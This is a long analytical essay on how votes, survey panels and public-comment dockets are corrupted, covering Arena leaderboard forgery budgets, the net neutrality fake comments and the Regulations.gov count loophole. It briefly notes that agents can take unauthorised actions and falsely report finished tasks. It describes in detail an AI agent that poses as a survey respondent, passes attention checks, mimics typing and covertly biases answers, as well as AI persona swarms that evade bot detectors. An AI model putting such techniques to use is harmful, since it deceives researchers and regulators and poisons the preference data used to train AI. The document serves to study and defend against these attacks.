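Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Certified Corruption Budgets*, assume that some votes may be false and calculate how many false votes a claim can tolerate. They imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets on model i in each comparison with model j. If i is no better than j and all the votes are genuine, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units.

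With a bet of size λ, a vote for i multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + λ/2. A forged vote can't do more than that. If the wealth has reached K, the claim that i is better therefore withstands

B = ln(0.05K) / ln(1 + λ/2)

forged votes, rounded down. For example, with λ = 0.2 and a wealth of 1 million, B is 113. Either the claim is correct or more than 113 votes were forged, and the chance that this statement is ever wrong is at most 5%. The guarantee holds even if the attacker sees every published figure and casts all the false votes at once. A stricter version covers genuine votes that somebody alters after seeing them, and it certifies about half as many.

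In Khosravi and Huo's analysis of 1.8 million Arena votes, claims about clearly separated models withstood about 1,300 to 2,000 forged votes. The claim about the closest of the four pairs they plotted withstood about 200. When they made claims about all pairs at once, they could not certify that GPT-4o was better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found across several leaderboards that close rankings are fragile even without an attacker.

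The limit for the web-traffic detector required the operator to know the attacker's share of the data. A certificate doesn't require this, because it gives the amount of manipulation that would be needed, and readers can judge whether that much is likely. A claim about two models also uses only the votes between them, so votes on a third model can't affect it. The disadvantage is that this approach ignores most of the data. The 129 models form 8,256 pairs, so 1.8 million votes average only about 220 per pair.

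### The dispute over private testing

Developers can also influence the ranking by choosing which of their models to enter. Arena lets them test unreleased models under anonymous labels. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) criticised this practice and reported that one developer had privately tested 27 variants. It argued that large developers benefit because they can test many variants and publish only the best.

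Part of the benefit is luck. Suppose a developer submits 27 identical models and each gets 1,000 votes, the minimum in Arena's policy. Each score then has a standard error of about 11 points on Arena's scale, so the highest of the 27 will on average be about 22 points too high. If that model then gets 2,000 new votes, the average overestimate shrinks to about 7 points.

Arena replied that it offers private testing to every developer, subject to capacity, under a policy that has been public since March 2024. It estimated the gain from this testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes arrive. It said the critics' figure of more than 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores. Arena also noted that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Sara Hooker,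 one of the critics, headed Cohere's research lab.

The effect of luck shrinks as new votes come in, as Arena says, but a developer can also pick the variant that best suits Arena's voters, and that advantage remains. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one it released. Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to optimise for human preference, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). They added the released version to the site and tightened their policies.

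According to The Decoder, the critics wanted Arena to keep every tested variant visible and to limit how many a developer could submit at once. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, does neither. Developers may still test several variants and receive the results privately. If they release a model after testing it this way, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

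Khosravi and Huo offer a way to account for the practice without banning it. They calculate that picking the best of 27 variants reduces a claim's margin by about 35 forged votes. That hardly matters for a claim that withstands 2,000 forged votes, but it is a sizeable part of the margin for one that withstands 200. The correction works only if Arena knows how many variants a developer tested, and it adjusts for luck but not for a variant's real appeal to Arena's voters.

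### Votes reused to train models

Arena's votes can also influence the models. Its operators have published some of the votes in the format used to train reward models. In 2024, a competition on the data-science site Kaggle gave entrants about 55,000 Arena votes and asked them to predict which answer a visitor would prefer, as a reward model does.

Arena also gives the developers conversations from private tests to help them improve their models. Singh and colleagues reported a 112% gain from training on Arena data. Arena objected that they had measured the gain on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, and that the result therefore shows nothing about scores on the site.

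Rigged votes in a published dataset can shift both the ranking and any reward model trained on the data. The two would then agree, so a developer who used one to check the other would be falsely reassured. An attacker's choice of prompts can cause a similar problem when researchers reuse those prompts to test later models, as Fleisig and colleagues point out, because the tests will favour models that resemble the one the attacker promoted.

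Arena now also publishes an alignment ranking. Its Alignment Index, introduced in October 2026, measures how often AI agents take unauthorised actions, attribute information to the wrong source or falsely report that they have finished a task. The company sells evaluations to the developers whose models it ranks, and it raised $200 million that same month at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report.

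The index draws on real sessions with agents, so the attacks on votes don't apply directly. But users still choose the tasks, so a developer with enough accounts could fill the record with tasks its own agent handles well.

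## Survey panels answered by machines

Anyone can vote on Arena, so its ranking reflects the preferences of whoever visits. A developer who wants the preferences of a particular population, such as adults in one country, can instead buy answers from a survey panel, a pool of people who answer questions for small payments. Panels are quick, and the buyer can ask for a mix of ages and regions. AI researchers and social scientists often use the same sources. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out that large image datasets and large psychological experiments have both relied on paid workers from sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and Prolific.

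### How panels recruit and screen their members

In an opt-in panel, people enrol themselves, often after seeing an advertisement or an email. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) explains that members can take as many surveys as they want and collect a small reward for each. This attracts people who rush through surveys without trying to answer truthfully, and some of them probably invent an age or ethnicity to qualify.

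Companies therefore check members when they join. A document from the UK's Food Standards Agency describes how the polling company YouGov looks for duplicate email addresses and contact details, false postcodes and members who live abroad. Surveys also contain attention checks, which might tell respondents to pick a particular option, and software can flag anyone who finishes too fast or gives the same answer throughout.

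The organizers of a probability panel choose its members instead of letting people volunteer. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the future of polling describes the usual American method, in which pollsters randomly select addresses from a list of all home addresses and invite the residents by post.

### An AI system that poses as a respondent

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tested whether survey checks still distinguish people from machines. Westwood's system has two parts. One reads the survey page and enters answers, imitating a person's reading speed, typing and mouse movements. The other, a language model (OpenAI's o4-mini in the main tests), answers as an invented person. Westwood drew each person's age, sex, race, education, income, state and party at random, using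 census estimates. The model kept a record of its earlier answers so that later ones would be consistent.

Westwood tested the system on 20 attention checks, using 300 invented people for each. It made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It never claimed to have done something impossible, such as visiting the moon, and it declined 97.7% of tasks that would have revealed unusual ability, such as reciting the US Constitution. Its average score of 75% on state capitals was unrealistically high, though it scored only 30% when posing as someone who had not finished high school.

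Each survey cost about $0.05 to complete, compared with a typical payment of $1.50. When Westwood added an instruction to favour the Republicans, the share of answers preferring a Republican for president in 2028 rose from 38% to 97%. The invented people still reported their original party, so a pollster who checked the sample's party balance would have seen nothing wrong.

The pass rate measures only the quality of the answers, because Westwood generated them without the slower part of the system, which operates the survey page. Westwood showed separately that the system could enter answers in ordinary survey software, but did not test whether it could join a commercial panel and stay on it.

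### How many false answers reverse a poll

Westwood also calculated how many false answers would have changed which candidate was ahead in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential election. The polls had an average of 1,599 respondents, and changing the leader would have taken between 10 and 52 false answers. Putting the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error would have taken 55 to 97.

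Suppose that of 1,000 genuine panel members, 520 choose A and 480 choose B. Forty false answers for B produce a tie, and one more puts B ahead. False answers then make up 3.9% of the enlarged sample. In general, if A's lead is a fraction D of the genuine sample, an attacker needs false answers to make up just over D/(1 + D) of the enlarged sample, the same formula as for the web-traffic detector.

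Answers from people who are merely saving effort have a different effect:

| Who adds the answers | How their answers split | Number needed to put B ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A coordinated attacker | All for B | 41 |
| Careless respondents with a shared bias | 65% for B, 35% for A | 134 |
| Careless respondents who click at random | 50% for each | No number is enough, on average |

At Westwood's price, 41 answers cost about two dollars. Getting them into the sample is harder. If a company invites members at random and everybody is equally likely to reply, an attacker needs about 4,000 accounts in a panel with 100,000 genuine members. But if genuine members answer one invitation in ten and the fake accounts answer every one, about 400 accounts are enough.

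### How common machine-written answers are

In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues asked MTurk workers to summarise medical abstracts and estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* that 33% to 46% of them used a language model. A follow-up with 168 workers on Prolific, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), classified as synthetic 55% of the summaries from workers who had copied text and 9% of those from workers who had not. Summarising is tedious for people and easy for a model, so these figures probably overstate how often workers used AI in ordinary surveys at the time.

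Three newer studies used more typical surveys. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, asked 250 people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025 and recorded what they typed, copied and pasted. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for AI agents on seven platforms. Prolific paid for the third study, which examined about 5,200 responses from 13 companies, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*

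| Study | What it counted | MTurk | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | Suspicious copying and pasting, or admitting AI use | 84% | 8% (Prolific) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Failing any of five tests for AI agents | 41% | 6% (Prolific) to 20% (Qualtrics) |
| Prolific's study | Text that a person probably did not write | 16% | Under 1% (12 companies) |

The figures for MTurk differ so much partly because the studies counted different things. Xu and Malkin included people who may only have asked a model to correct their grammar. Zhang and colleagues looked for agents, but their tests can also catch people who paste text or look up answers. When the team first gave the same survey to 211 people in person, 2.4% failed the tests. The 6% failure rate on Prolific is not reliably higher than that.

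Westwood objected to the third study because Prolific has a financial interest in the result and outsiders cannot examine its detection tool. The independent result from Zhang and colleagues supports Prolific's claim about its own members, but gives less support to the claim that the problem is negligible almost everywhere else. MTurk did much worse in all three studies, and it stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

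### Saving effort and steering the result

Many false answers come from people who want the payment and do not care about the result. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that researcher Leib Litman traced apparent bots to people abroad who answered surveys for money. He found that some of them spoke little English.

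Such answers often share a bias. In a survey that Pew ran just after the 2024 election, respondents who answered "yes" to nearly everything favoured Donald Trump by 30 points. In an earlier study, similar respondents claimed to have voted for Joe Biden in 2020 by margins of 34 to 51 points. Mercer suggests that many simply name the winner. AI use can add another bias. Xu and Malkin found that suspected AI users' written answers were more alike in meaning than other people's. The suspected AI users also reported being more comfortable with drones recording them in private spaces, although careless clicking could also explain that.

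If raters use a language model to choose the better of two answers, their preference labels record the model's choices rather than their own. A developer who evaluates a similar model against those labels would then overestimate how much people approve of it.

A coordinated attacker chooses the direction of the bias and can answer all the other questions honestly. None of these studies found such an attack, though they were not designed to look for one. Ordinary fraud can still change a published result. In April 2025, the Bible Society used a YouGov survey to report that 12% of people in England and Wales attended church at least monthly, up from 8% in 2018. Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses* reports that YouGov had not applied some of its anti-fraud measures properly and later found enough fraudulent respondents to change the main result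 by a few percentage points. YouGov did not say whether the fraudulent respondents had used AI.

The survey was especially vulnerable to fraud because it set quotas for young people by ethnicity. As YouGov explains, fraud has a larger effect in groups that are hard to reach, because few genuine members are available. Ten false answers are 1% of a survey of 1,000, but if they all fall in a group of 50, they are 20% of that group. A developer who wants the views of a small minority faces the same problem.

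### Replies from methodologists and panel companies

*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) argues that Westwood treats three problems as one: people who use AI to help with their answers, agents that complete a survey when someone gives them a link, and agents that remain undetected in a managed panel. Westwood demonstrated only that an agent can complete a survey. To stay in a panel, it would also need a credible account history and have to evade checks on its device and on patterns across many surveys.

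This is a strong objection to the claim of an "existential" threat, and the account arithmetic above supports it. The objection is weaker for marketplaces that send respondents straight to a buyer's survey, because the panel company can't observe what respondents do there. Westwood released the code that generates answers and withheld only the scripts that submit them, contrary to Rothschild and colleagues' complaint that the code was withheld. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected the reply. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise the company.

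The panel company Verasight accepted more of the criticism. Its *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025) concedes that undetected agents could bias results because they answer differently from people, but argues that the problem is solvable.

### Identity checks and trap questions

Mercer compared three ways of removing bad respondents from an opt-in survey of 11,114 American adults. The first used trap questions about things almost nobody has done, such as visiting the International Space Station, which 10% of respondents claimed. The second used an automated service to screen people before the survey. The third matched names and addresses to a national file of registered voters and discarded everyone without a match. Mercer used 15 questions as a test, because careful respondents should rarely answer "yes" to ten or more of them, and the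 order of the options should hardly affect their answers.

| Method | Respondents removed | Said "yes" to ten or more questions | Average effect of answer order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% | 7 points |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% | 3 points |
| Automated screening | 48% | 2% | 4 points |
| Voter matching | 64% | 12% | 9 points |

The identity check made the data worse. About half the respondents refused to give their names and addresses, and they were more careful than those who agreed. Some bogus respondents also gave details that matched a real voter, who may have been someone else. The check therefore reduced privacy and made the sample less representative without improving accuracy.

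A stricter check, such as comparing a face with an identity document, might work better against duplicate accounts. Westwood points out that it would not guarantee that the person who passed the check answers the survey, and it could deter people from taking surveys on sensitive subjects. Trap questions are cheap and worked well here, but Westwood's system passed every question of this kind.

### Typing patterns and hidden tests

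Behavioural signals look more promising against agents. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, a check on typing speed, rhythm and pasting flagged every commercial agent working without human help and none of the people tested in person. Six agents built by independent experts who did not know the tests also failed. Methods that study only the answers do worse. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) found that existing detectors identified agents' surveys little better than chance. Looking for patterns across all of a respondent's answers raised the average AUROC from 0.61 to 0.75.

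Recording keystrokes reduces respondents' privacy, and they should know about it, as they did in Xu and Malkin's study. Restricting what respondents can do may also backfire. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on MTurk, 29% of respondents gave irrelevant or one-word answers.

One agent passed the tests by Zhang and colleagues every time. Its designer knew all the tests and could practise on the survey, but did not try to defeat reCAPTCHA. The agent cost $6.23 per survey and respondents received $1, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody could profit from it. But an attacker who wants to change a result does not need to profit. At that price, the 41 answers in the example would cost about $255, plus the accounts and the agent's development. Keeping the tests secret and changing them often is therefore a more important protection than the price.

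### Random addresses and in-person samples

Pew recruits panel members by random address, so an attacker cannot join by creating accounts. Members take fewer than two surveys a month and earn an average of $11 per survey, so a member who cheated with AI would make about $22 a month. In Pew's hypothetical comparison, someone running five false accounts on opt-in panels could make $30,000. A selected member could still let a model answer, but an attacker who wanted 4% of the sample would need to control or recruit about 4% of the members.

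The main drawback of random selection is its cost, because recruiting people by post and offering telephone interviews take time and labour. It also does not guarantee a good survey, and Pew acknowledges that poor weighting has made some probability polls badly wrong. An opt-in poll may give a similar answer for less money when the question is simple and the aim is to measure the opinions of all adults.

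Meeting respondents in person provides the clearest evidence that they are human. Andrew Gordon, who led Prolific's study, argues against returning to in-person research because it is slow and the people a research team can easily meet may represent the population less well than an online sample. Zhang and colleagues used their in-person sample to learn how often real people fail each test. Some tests that might have looked useful had a failure rate above 16% among these respondents.

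### Comparison with known figures

A company can also compare a panel's answers with facts about the population. NatCen's *No revival in sight* describes an independent random-address survey that contradicted the Bible Society's report and exposed a problem the original survey company had missed. The survey found that 5% of British adults attended a Christian service weekly in both 2024 and 2025, down from 8% in 2018. SSRS, another survey company, recommends running a random sample alongside an opt-in one to find bad data.

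This works less well against a small, deliberate shift. In the worked example, 41 false answers lower A's share by two percentage points, from 52% to just under 50%. Two samples of 1,000 honest respondents can easily differ by four points by chance. Checking the panel against census figures would not help either if the false respondents gave plausible ages and incomes, as Westwood's did. There are also no official figures on which chatbot answers people prefer.

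Cleaning the data can move an estimate further from the truth. Before Mercer removed anybody, Trump and Kamala Harris were tied in the 2024 survey. Removing respondents with any of the three methods put Harris 3 to 7 points ahead, although Trump won the election. Harris's supporters were probably overrepresented among the genuine respondents, and the bogus answers had hidden this.

### Safeguards in preference datasets

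Some developers document how they collected preference labels. The PRISM dataset, published in 2024, contains ratings of chatbot answers by 1,500 people in 75 countries. It lists Prolific as the source of its raters and links each rating to an anonymous rater profile, so outsiders can look for groups with unusual patterns. The developers of the social chatbot described earlier reported that three people judged each pair of answers. These measures help with careless or colluding raters, but they do not establish that a person made each judgment. PRISM also appeared two years before Zhang and colleagues tested their methods for detecting agents.

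It is unclear how widely developers now check whether their raters are AI agents. They could at least name the platform they use, since the rate of failed tests was about seven times as high on MTurk as on Prolific. Westwood wants panel companies to also disclose how often they recheck identities, how many surveys a member may take, and whether members log in from where they say they live. The Bible Society had no such information. According to The Tablet's *Bible Society pulls flawed ‘Quiet Revival’ report*, it could not inspect YouGov's anti-fraud systems and had to rely on repeated assurances that the data were sound.

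## False comments in public consultations

Government consultations usually accept comments from anyone, including people who give no name or someone else's, whereas a survey company chooses whom to invite. In the United States, a federal agency that proposes a new rule must normally publish it and invite comments, which it collects in an online file called a docket. More than 200 agencies use a shared website, Regulations.gov, while a few, including the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), run their own.

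### Counting comments and weighing arguments

The Administrative Procedure Act gives the public a chance to submit "data, views, or arguments". An agency must consider the relevant material it receives, and courts expect it to respond to any comment that raises a significant issue, according to *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) points out that the Act does not require an agency to consider how many comments it received. A single comment from an engineer showing that a proposed limit is impossible to meet can matter more than 100,000 comments from people who dislike the limit.

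Stuart Shapiro, a former official at the White House Office of Management and Budget, told Stat News (*Flood of comments on White House grantmaking overhaul is largely negative*, 2026) that no administration lets comment totals affect its final decision. If so, false comments should do little harm, because an argument is equally good whoever sends it. ACUS notes an exception for commenters who claim first-hand knowledge. If someone falsely claims to live beside a polluting factory, the agency receives false evidence as well as a false name.

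In practice, agencies publish comment counts, journalists report them and campaigners cite them as support. Marcum and Paine found that the average number of comments agencies published on Regulations.gov rose from 279,000 a year between 2008 and 2015 to 1.52 million a year between 2016 and 2025, mainly because a few dockets attracted very large responses.

### The 2017 net neutrality docket

In 2017, the FCC proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. It received about 22 million comments. Four years later, the New York Attorney General, Letitia James, reported that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) gives the breakdown:

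| Source of the false comments | Number | Position on the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors working for the broadband industry | 8.5 million | Repeal |
| A 19-year-old college student | 7.7 million | Keep |
| Unknown | 1.6 million | Keep |

Of the false comments, 9.3 million favoured keeping the rules and 8.5 million opposed them, so they would largely have cancelled out in a simple tally. But an official who wanted to know what real commenters thought would have had to find about 4 million genuine comments among the 22 million.

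Broadband for America, a coalition of internet providers and trade groups, paid $4.2 million for its side of the campaign, or about 49 cents per false comment. It hired companies that collect and sell people's contact details to recruit supporters with advertisements and prizes such as gift cards, but nearly all of these companies invented the responses. Because the campaign was secret, it would have been astroturfing even if the participants had been willing. The contractors made it a Sybil attack by fabricating participation under real people's names.

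One contractor copied the details of about 1.4 million people from hacked records posted online in 2016. It took about 100,000 more from comments it had supplied for another FCC proceeding a year earlier, according to the Attorney General's findings quoted in BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”*. ITPro's *Most comments in FCC net neutrality consultation were reportedly fake* describes how other contractors reused the details of people who had once registered on their websites. The student used software to submit comments under made-up names.

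### What exposed the campaign

Some of the first evidence came from people who found comments in the docket under their own names or those of dead relatives. BuzzFeed News' 2019 investigation *The New Way To Hack Democracy* describes a woman in Oregon who found a comment in her mother's name, dated more than a year after her mother had died.

The wording provided more evidence. Jeff Kao, a data scientist, grouped similar comments and found that 1.3 million were versions of a single template in which software had swapped some of the words. On the other side of the debate, nearly 8 million comments consisted of the same sentence and came with email addresses from a website that generates fake ones. Many of these comments gave streets that do not exist in the cities named.

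The FCC had also let campaigns upload comments in bulk, which left a record of who had sent them. BuzzFeed News obtained the records and compared samples of the email addresses with known data breaches. In one group of 1.9 million comments, 94% of the addresses appeared in the same breach. For every other large uploader, the overlap with that breach was at most 50%. Media Bridge, the consultancy that uploaded the group, denied fraud and argued that most Americans' details appear in breached databases. That could explain a high overlap with breaches in general, but hardly a 94% overlap with a single breach. Of about 100,000 names and addresses in an earlier campaign on television set-top boxes, 99.9% reappeared a year later in the comments Media Bridge uploaded on net neutrality, a higher share than honest recruiters could expect to sign up again.

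Journalists warned about the false comments while the docket was open, and Kao published his analysis in November 2017, but the FCC still voted to repeal the rules on 14 December. Proof of who was responsible did not come until 2021. The commissioners split 3–2 along party lines, so the comments probably did not decide the result, though James's office found that they had given the FCC "cover".

The companies that supplied the false comments settled with the Attorney General in two rounds. The figures come from Insurance Journal (2023).

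| Company | False comments in this docket | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 4.8 million | $4.4 million, shared by the first three companies |
| React2Media | 329,000 | |
| Opt-Intelligence | More than 250,000 | |
| LCX | 1.5 million | $500,000 |
| Lead ID | 1.5 million | $30,000 |
| Ifficient (an intermediary) | More than 840,000 | $85,000 |

Lead ID paid two cents per false comment and had also fabricated more than half a million responses in other campaigns. Investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud. Law&Crime reported that investigators also did not find that the companies had broken New York law. The penalties therefore fell on the contractors, not the companies that had funded the campaign.

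### How one person could add a million to the count

Until September 2026, a commenter could inflate the public count on Regulations.gov using only their own name, whereas the contractors in 2017 had needed a name for every comment. A commenter who attached a file could indicate on the form that it contained comments from more than one person or organisation, then enter any number up to 999,999, which the site added to the public total.

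Marcum and Haddad tested this on a docket about federal land management (*GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, 2026). The docket's comment count was 310 on 16 July 2026. They submitted one comment and entered 999,999 as the number of comments, and by the next day the count was above a million. Their comment was about 0.3% of the submissions but 99.97% of the total count. It added about two thirds as many comments as agencies publish on the whole site in an average year.

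Defences against fake commenters, such as CAPTCHAs, identity checks and searches for copied text, would not have stopped this comment, because Marcum and Haddad were real people who submitted it only once and whose text duplicated nobody else's. An attacker normally has to add many observations to move the average in a network detector, whereas this form let anyone set how much weight their own comment carried.

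The flaw came to light because of a proposed OMB rule that would give political appointees more control over federal grants. When comments closed on 13 July, the site showed a total of nearly 500,000, and many journalists repeated this figure, including the science policy reporter McKenzie (2026). The Environmental Protection Network, which opposes the rule, presented the volume as a sign of public concern in its press release *Nearly 500,000 Comments Submitted in Response to Trump Administration’s Proposal* (2026). The site still shows 496,606 comments received but only 164,654 posted, and Marcum and Haddad treat the lower figure as the true count.

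Nobody has shown that someone inflated this total on purpose. An organisation could have uploaded a petition with 100,000 real signatures and truthfully entered 100,000. A reader who responded to Marcum and Haddad's first article, *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg* (2026), had audited attachments from 2005 to 2020 that claimed to represent more than 99 comments. The reader found inflated numbers only in attachments that did not come from legitimate organisations. Some of the missing 332,000 may therefore be real people who signed something. The first article also underestimated the true total, guessing that it was close to the 50,000 or so comments then posted, less than a third of the eventual number.

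The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question on 4 September 2026 and clarified the label on the count six days later, but it did not correct the old totals. Marcum and Haddad then checked a random sample of 300 proposed rules for other suspicious gaps between the number of comments received and the number posted. Most of the counts matched closely, but a maintenance order for one model of aircraft had 656,575 comments received and 4 posted. A gap does not prove manipulation, because some agencies post one letter to represent thousands of identical ones. Largely for that reason, one rule on water pollution had 121,798 comments received and 2,095 posted.

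### Local decisions where opposition counts

The number of comments matters more when a regulator has to judge what the public wants. The Ohio Power Siting Board may refuse a permit if a project does not serve the "public interest", and it has often treated local opposition as decisive. In January 2026, it heard evidence on Crossroads Solar, a proposed 94-megawatt solar farm. A vice president of the developer had found at least 34 opposing comments from people who apparently gave false names or falsely claimed to live in the county. Canary Media reporters searched voter records and an online directory, but could match only one of the 34 to the stated town, and their email to that person bounced (*Are faked public comments about to tank an Ohio solar farm?*, 2026).

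After the developer removed the apparently false, anonymous and duplicate comments, 78% of the remaining commenters supported the project. Support was 58% within the county and 44% in the three townships where the panels would stand. The developer stood to benefit from a favourable count. Some of the anonymous comments may also have come from real residents who did not want to quarrel with their neighbours.

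The board refused the permit. It acknowledged the suspect comments but found substantial opposition without them, according to Kowalski in *Ohio blocks big solar farm, despite apparently fake public comments*. The developer's own figures also showed substantial opposition in the townships. The board's staff had changed their recommendation after one township's trustees voted 2–1 against the project. Opponents had earlier claimed that residents were against it by 10 to 1, a figure that did not hold up under cross-examination. If such claims influenced the trustees, removing false comments from the docket afterwards could not undo that influence.

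In June 2025, the air quality regulator for the Los Angeles region voted 7 to 5 to reject limits on gas heaters. It had received more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-powered campaigning. Most proposals attract fewer than ten. The headline of *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times report republished by Government Technology, makes a stronger claim than the article itself. It was unclear how the campaign had used AI, almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge the rules in court.

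Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick later denied using AI in this campaign. CiviClick says it contacted more than half a million people, so 20,000 messages would be a response rate of about 4%, which is believable. But one email thanked the agency's head for opposing a rule that his own staff had written, and some people told the agency they knew nothing about the comments submitted in their names. Takemura describes similar denials from ten people in the San Francisco Bay Area and from supposed constituents of two county commissioners in North Carolina.

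### Comments written by AI and groups of false personas

In 2021, Farrell and Schneier warned in *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming* that investigators had caught the net neutrality campaign because it was crude, and that AI would make convincing comments easy to produce. They are right about the wording, since a language model can write a million comments that share no template, and Kao's method would then find much less. But a language model would not have hidden the overlap with a single data breach, the upload records or the comments submitted in dead people's names.

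AI authorship is also a poor test of whether a comment is false. Someone who struggles with formal English may ask a model to express a view they really hold, while a contractor can put a stolen name under a letter that a person wrote. In Southern California, the most important question is whether the people named had agreed to the messages. ACUS treats computer-generated and falsely attributed comments as separate problems, but it advises agencies to flag comments they identify as computer-generated. If officials gave flagged comments less weight, they would now discount comments from many honest people.

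*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious attack, in which one operator runs thousands of AI personas that remember their past, join online communities, adapt to each community's slang and test which messages work. Older networks of automated accounts repeated a script, and detectors looked for accounts that behaved too much alike. Personas that vary their wording and timing would evade such detectors, and could make it look as if many unconnected people had reached the same view.

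Schroeder and colleagues stress that a crowd's judgment is informative only if its members judge independently. A standard formula shows how quickly the value falls. If every pair of n judgments has a correlation of ρ, their average is worth as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judgments. With a correlation of only 0.01, 10,000 judgments are worth about 99. The formula applies equally to real people who have all heard the same campaign.

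The paper is mainly a forecast and a set of policy proposals, but it also cites evidence against large effects so far. In Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. Several of the abilities the paper describes matter less in a docket, where a persona can comment once and leave. A group of personas might have more influence by first persuading real residents or local officials, whose comments would then be genuine.

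### From dockets to records of public values

An official writing a federal rule can guard against false comments by weighing the arguments and ignoring how many comments make each one. This works less well when the question is what people value. If some people want an AI system to put frankness before kindness and others want the opposite, both may have good reasons, and a developer who wants to follow the public has to know how many hold each view. The developer's task is closer to the Ohio board's than to the FCC's.

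Even a docket with no false comments would be a poor measure of public opinion, since people who choose to comment may differ from everyone else. Kao estimated that 99.7% of the comments that did not look duplicated or prewritten favoured keeping net neutrality. Polls showed substantial but not near-unanimous support for the rules. A developer who used such a docket as a baseline would greatly overestimate public agreement.

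False comments could be harder to correct late in AI development than in rulemaking. An agency can mark a comment as false years afterwards, but a developer who has trained a model on a false tally may have to retrain it. Schroeder and colleagues expect fabricated online discussion to enter training data in a similar way, even without a public consultation.

### Deduplication and honest campaigns

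Software that groups identical comments lets officials read each argument once. ACUS recommends that agencies share such a tool, which would have reduced nearly 8 million copies of one sentence in the FCC docket to a single entry. Grouping does not show how many people agree with that sentence. Form letters often come from real people who care about an issue and trust an organisation to word it for them, and ACUS says that widespread participation through mass comments is not a problem in itself. ACUS advises agencies that post only one example of identical comments to include the copies in the reported total, and to report their number separately if they can.

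Discarding duplicate comments would favour people with the time and confidence to write their own. It would also help attackers who use AI to vary the text, since their comments would be kept while the identical comments from an honest petition would be reduced to one.

The reader who audited the attachments proposes letting recognised organisations submit comments in bulk for their members, perhaps after giving a tax number. Officials would then have somebody to hold responsible, as they did with the upload records in 2017. But a few neighbours organising against a power line may have no tax number, and an established organisation can still rely on a dishonest contractor. A list of the members represented would be more useful than a count, because the agency would have people to ask.

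### Checking identities

Checking that each name and address belongs to a real person would have caught most of the student's comments, but not those of the contractor who copied 1.4 million real people's details. Mercer's matching of survey respondents to voter records had the same weakness. In Ohio, it is reasonable to suspect a name that is missing from voter records and a directory, but those sources can also omit people who recently moved or never registered to vote.

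Checking commenters' faces against identity documents could put people off, as with survey panels, and would exclude anyone without documents. This is a serious drawback when the consultation is about a technical rule, because an anonymous comment may contain the one fact the agency needs. A strict check is easier to justify when the agency is counting public support, since each comment is supposed to represent one person.

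### Asking commenters to confirm

An agency can instead ask a random sample of the people named whether they sent their comments. This leaves the docket open to everyone and works no matter how well the comments are written. The Los Angeles regulator tried something similar when it contacted 172 people. Five replied: two confirmed their comments, and three knew nothing about the comments submitted in their names.

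Three of the five people who replied said they had not sent the comments, but 167 others did not reply. The false share among those contacted could therefore be anywhere from 2%, if all 167 had sent their comments, to 99%, if none had. The agency rightly drew no conclusion about the whole batch. If the 172 people contacted had been a random sample and all had replied, it could have estimated the false share to within about 7.5 percentage points, so it needed a higher response rate rather than more people to contact.

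Treating a failure to reply as proof of fraud would be worse than not checking. Suppose a docket contains 20,000 comments against a rule, of which 8,000 are genuine, and 6,000 comments for it, all genuine. If every supporter replies but only half the genuine opponents do, an agency that discards comments from people who don't reply will count 4,000 opponents and 6,000 supporters, and wrongly conclude that most people support the rule. Members of a large campaign may well be less likely to reply than people who wrote their own letters, so an honest campaign could lose its majority.

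A smaller sample that staff follow up by telephone and post would give a better estimate. The message should include the comment, because someone who clicked a button on a campaign's website months ago may not remember it. Staff also need contact details from somewhere other than the comment, since an attacker who supplied the email address can answer the email. The agency would have to finish this check before it makes its decision. ACUS recommends letting people disown false comments even after the deadline, but they can only do so if they find out about them, as people in the sample would from the letter.

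## Public input used to set the values of AI systems

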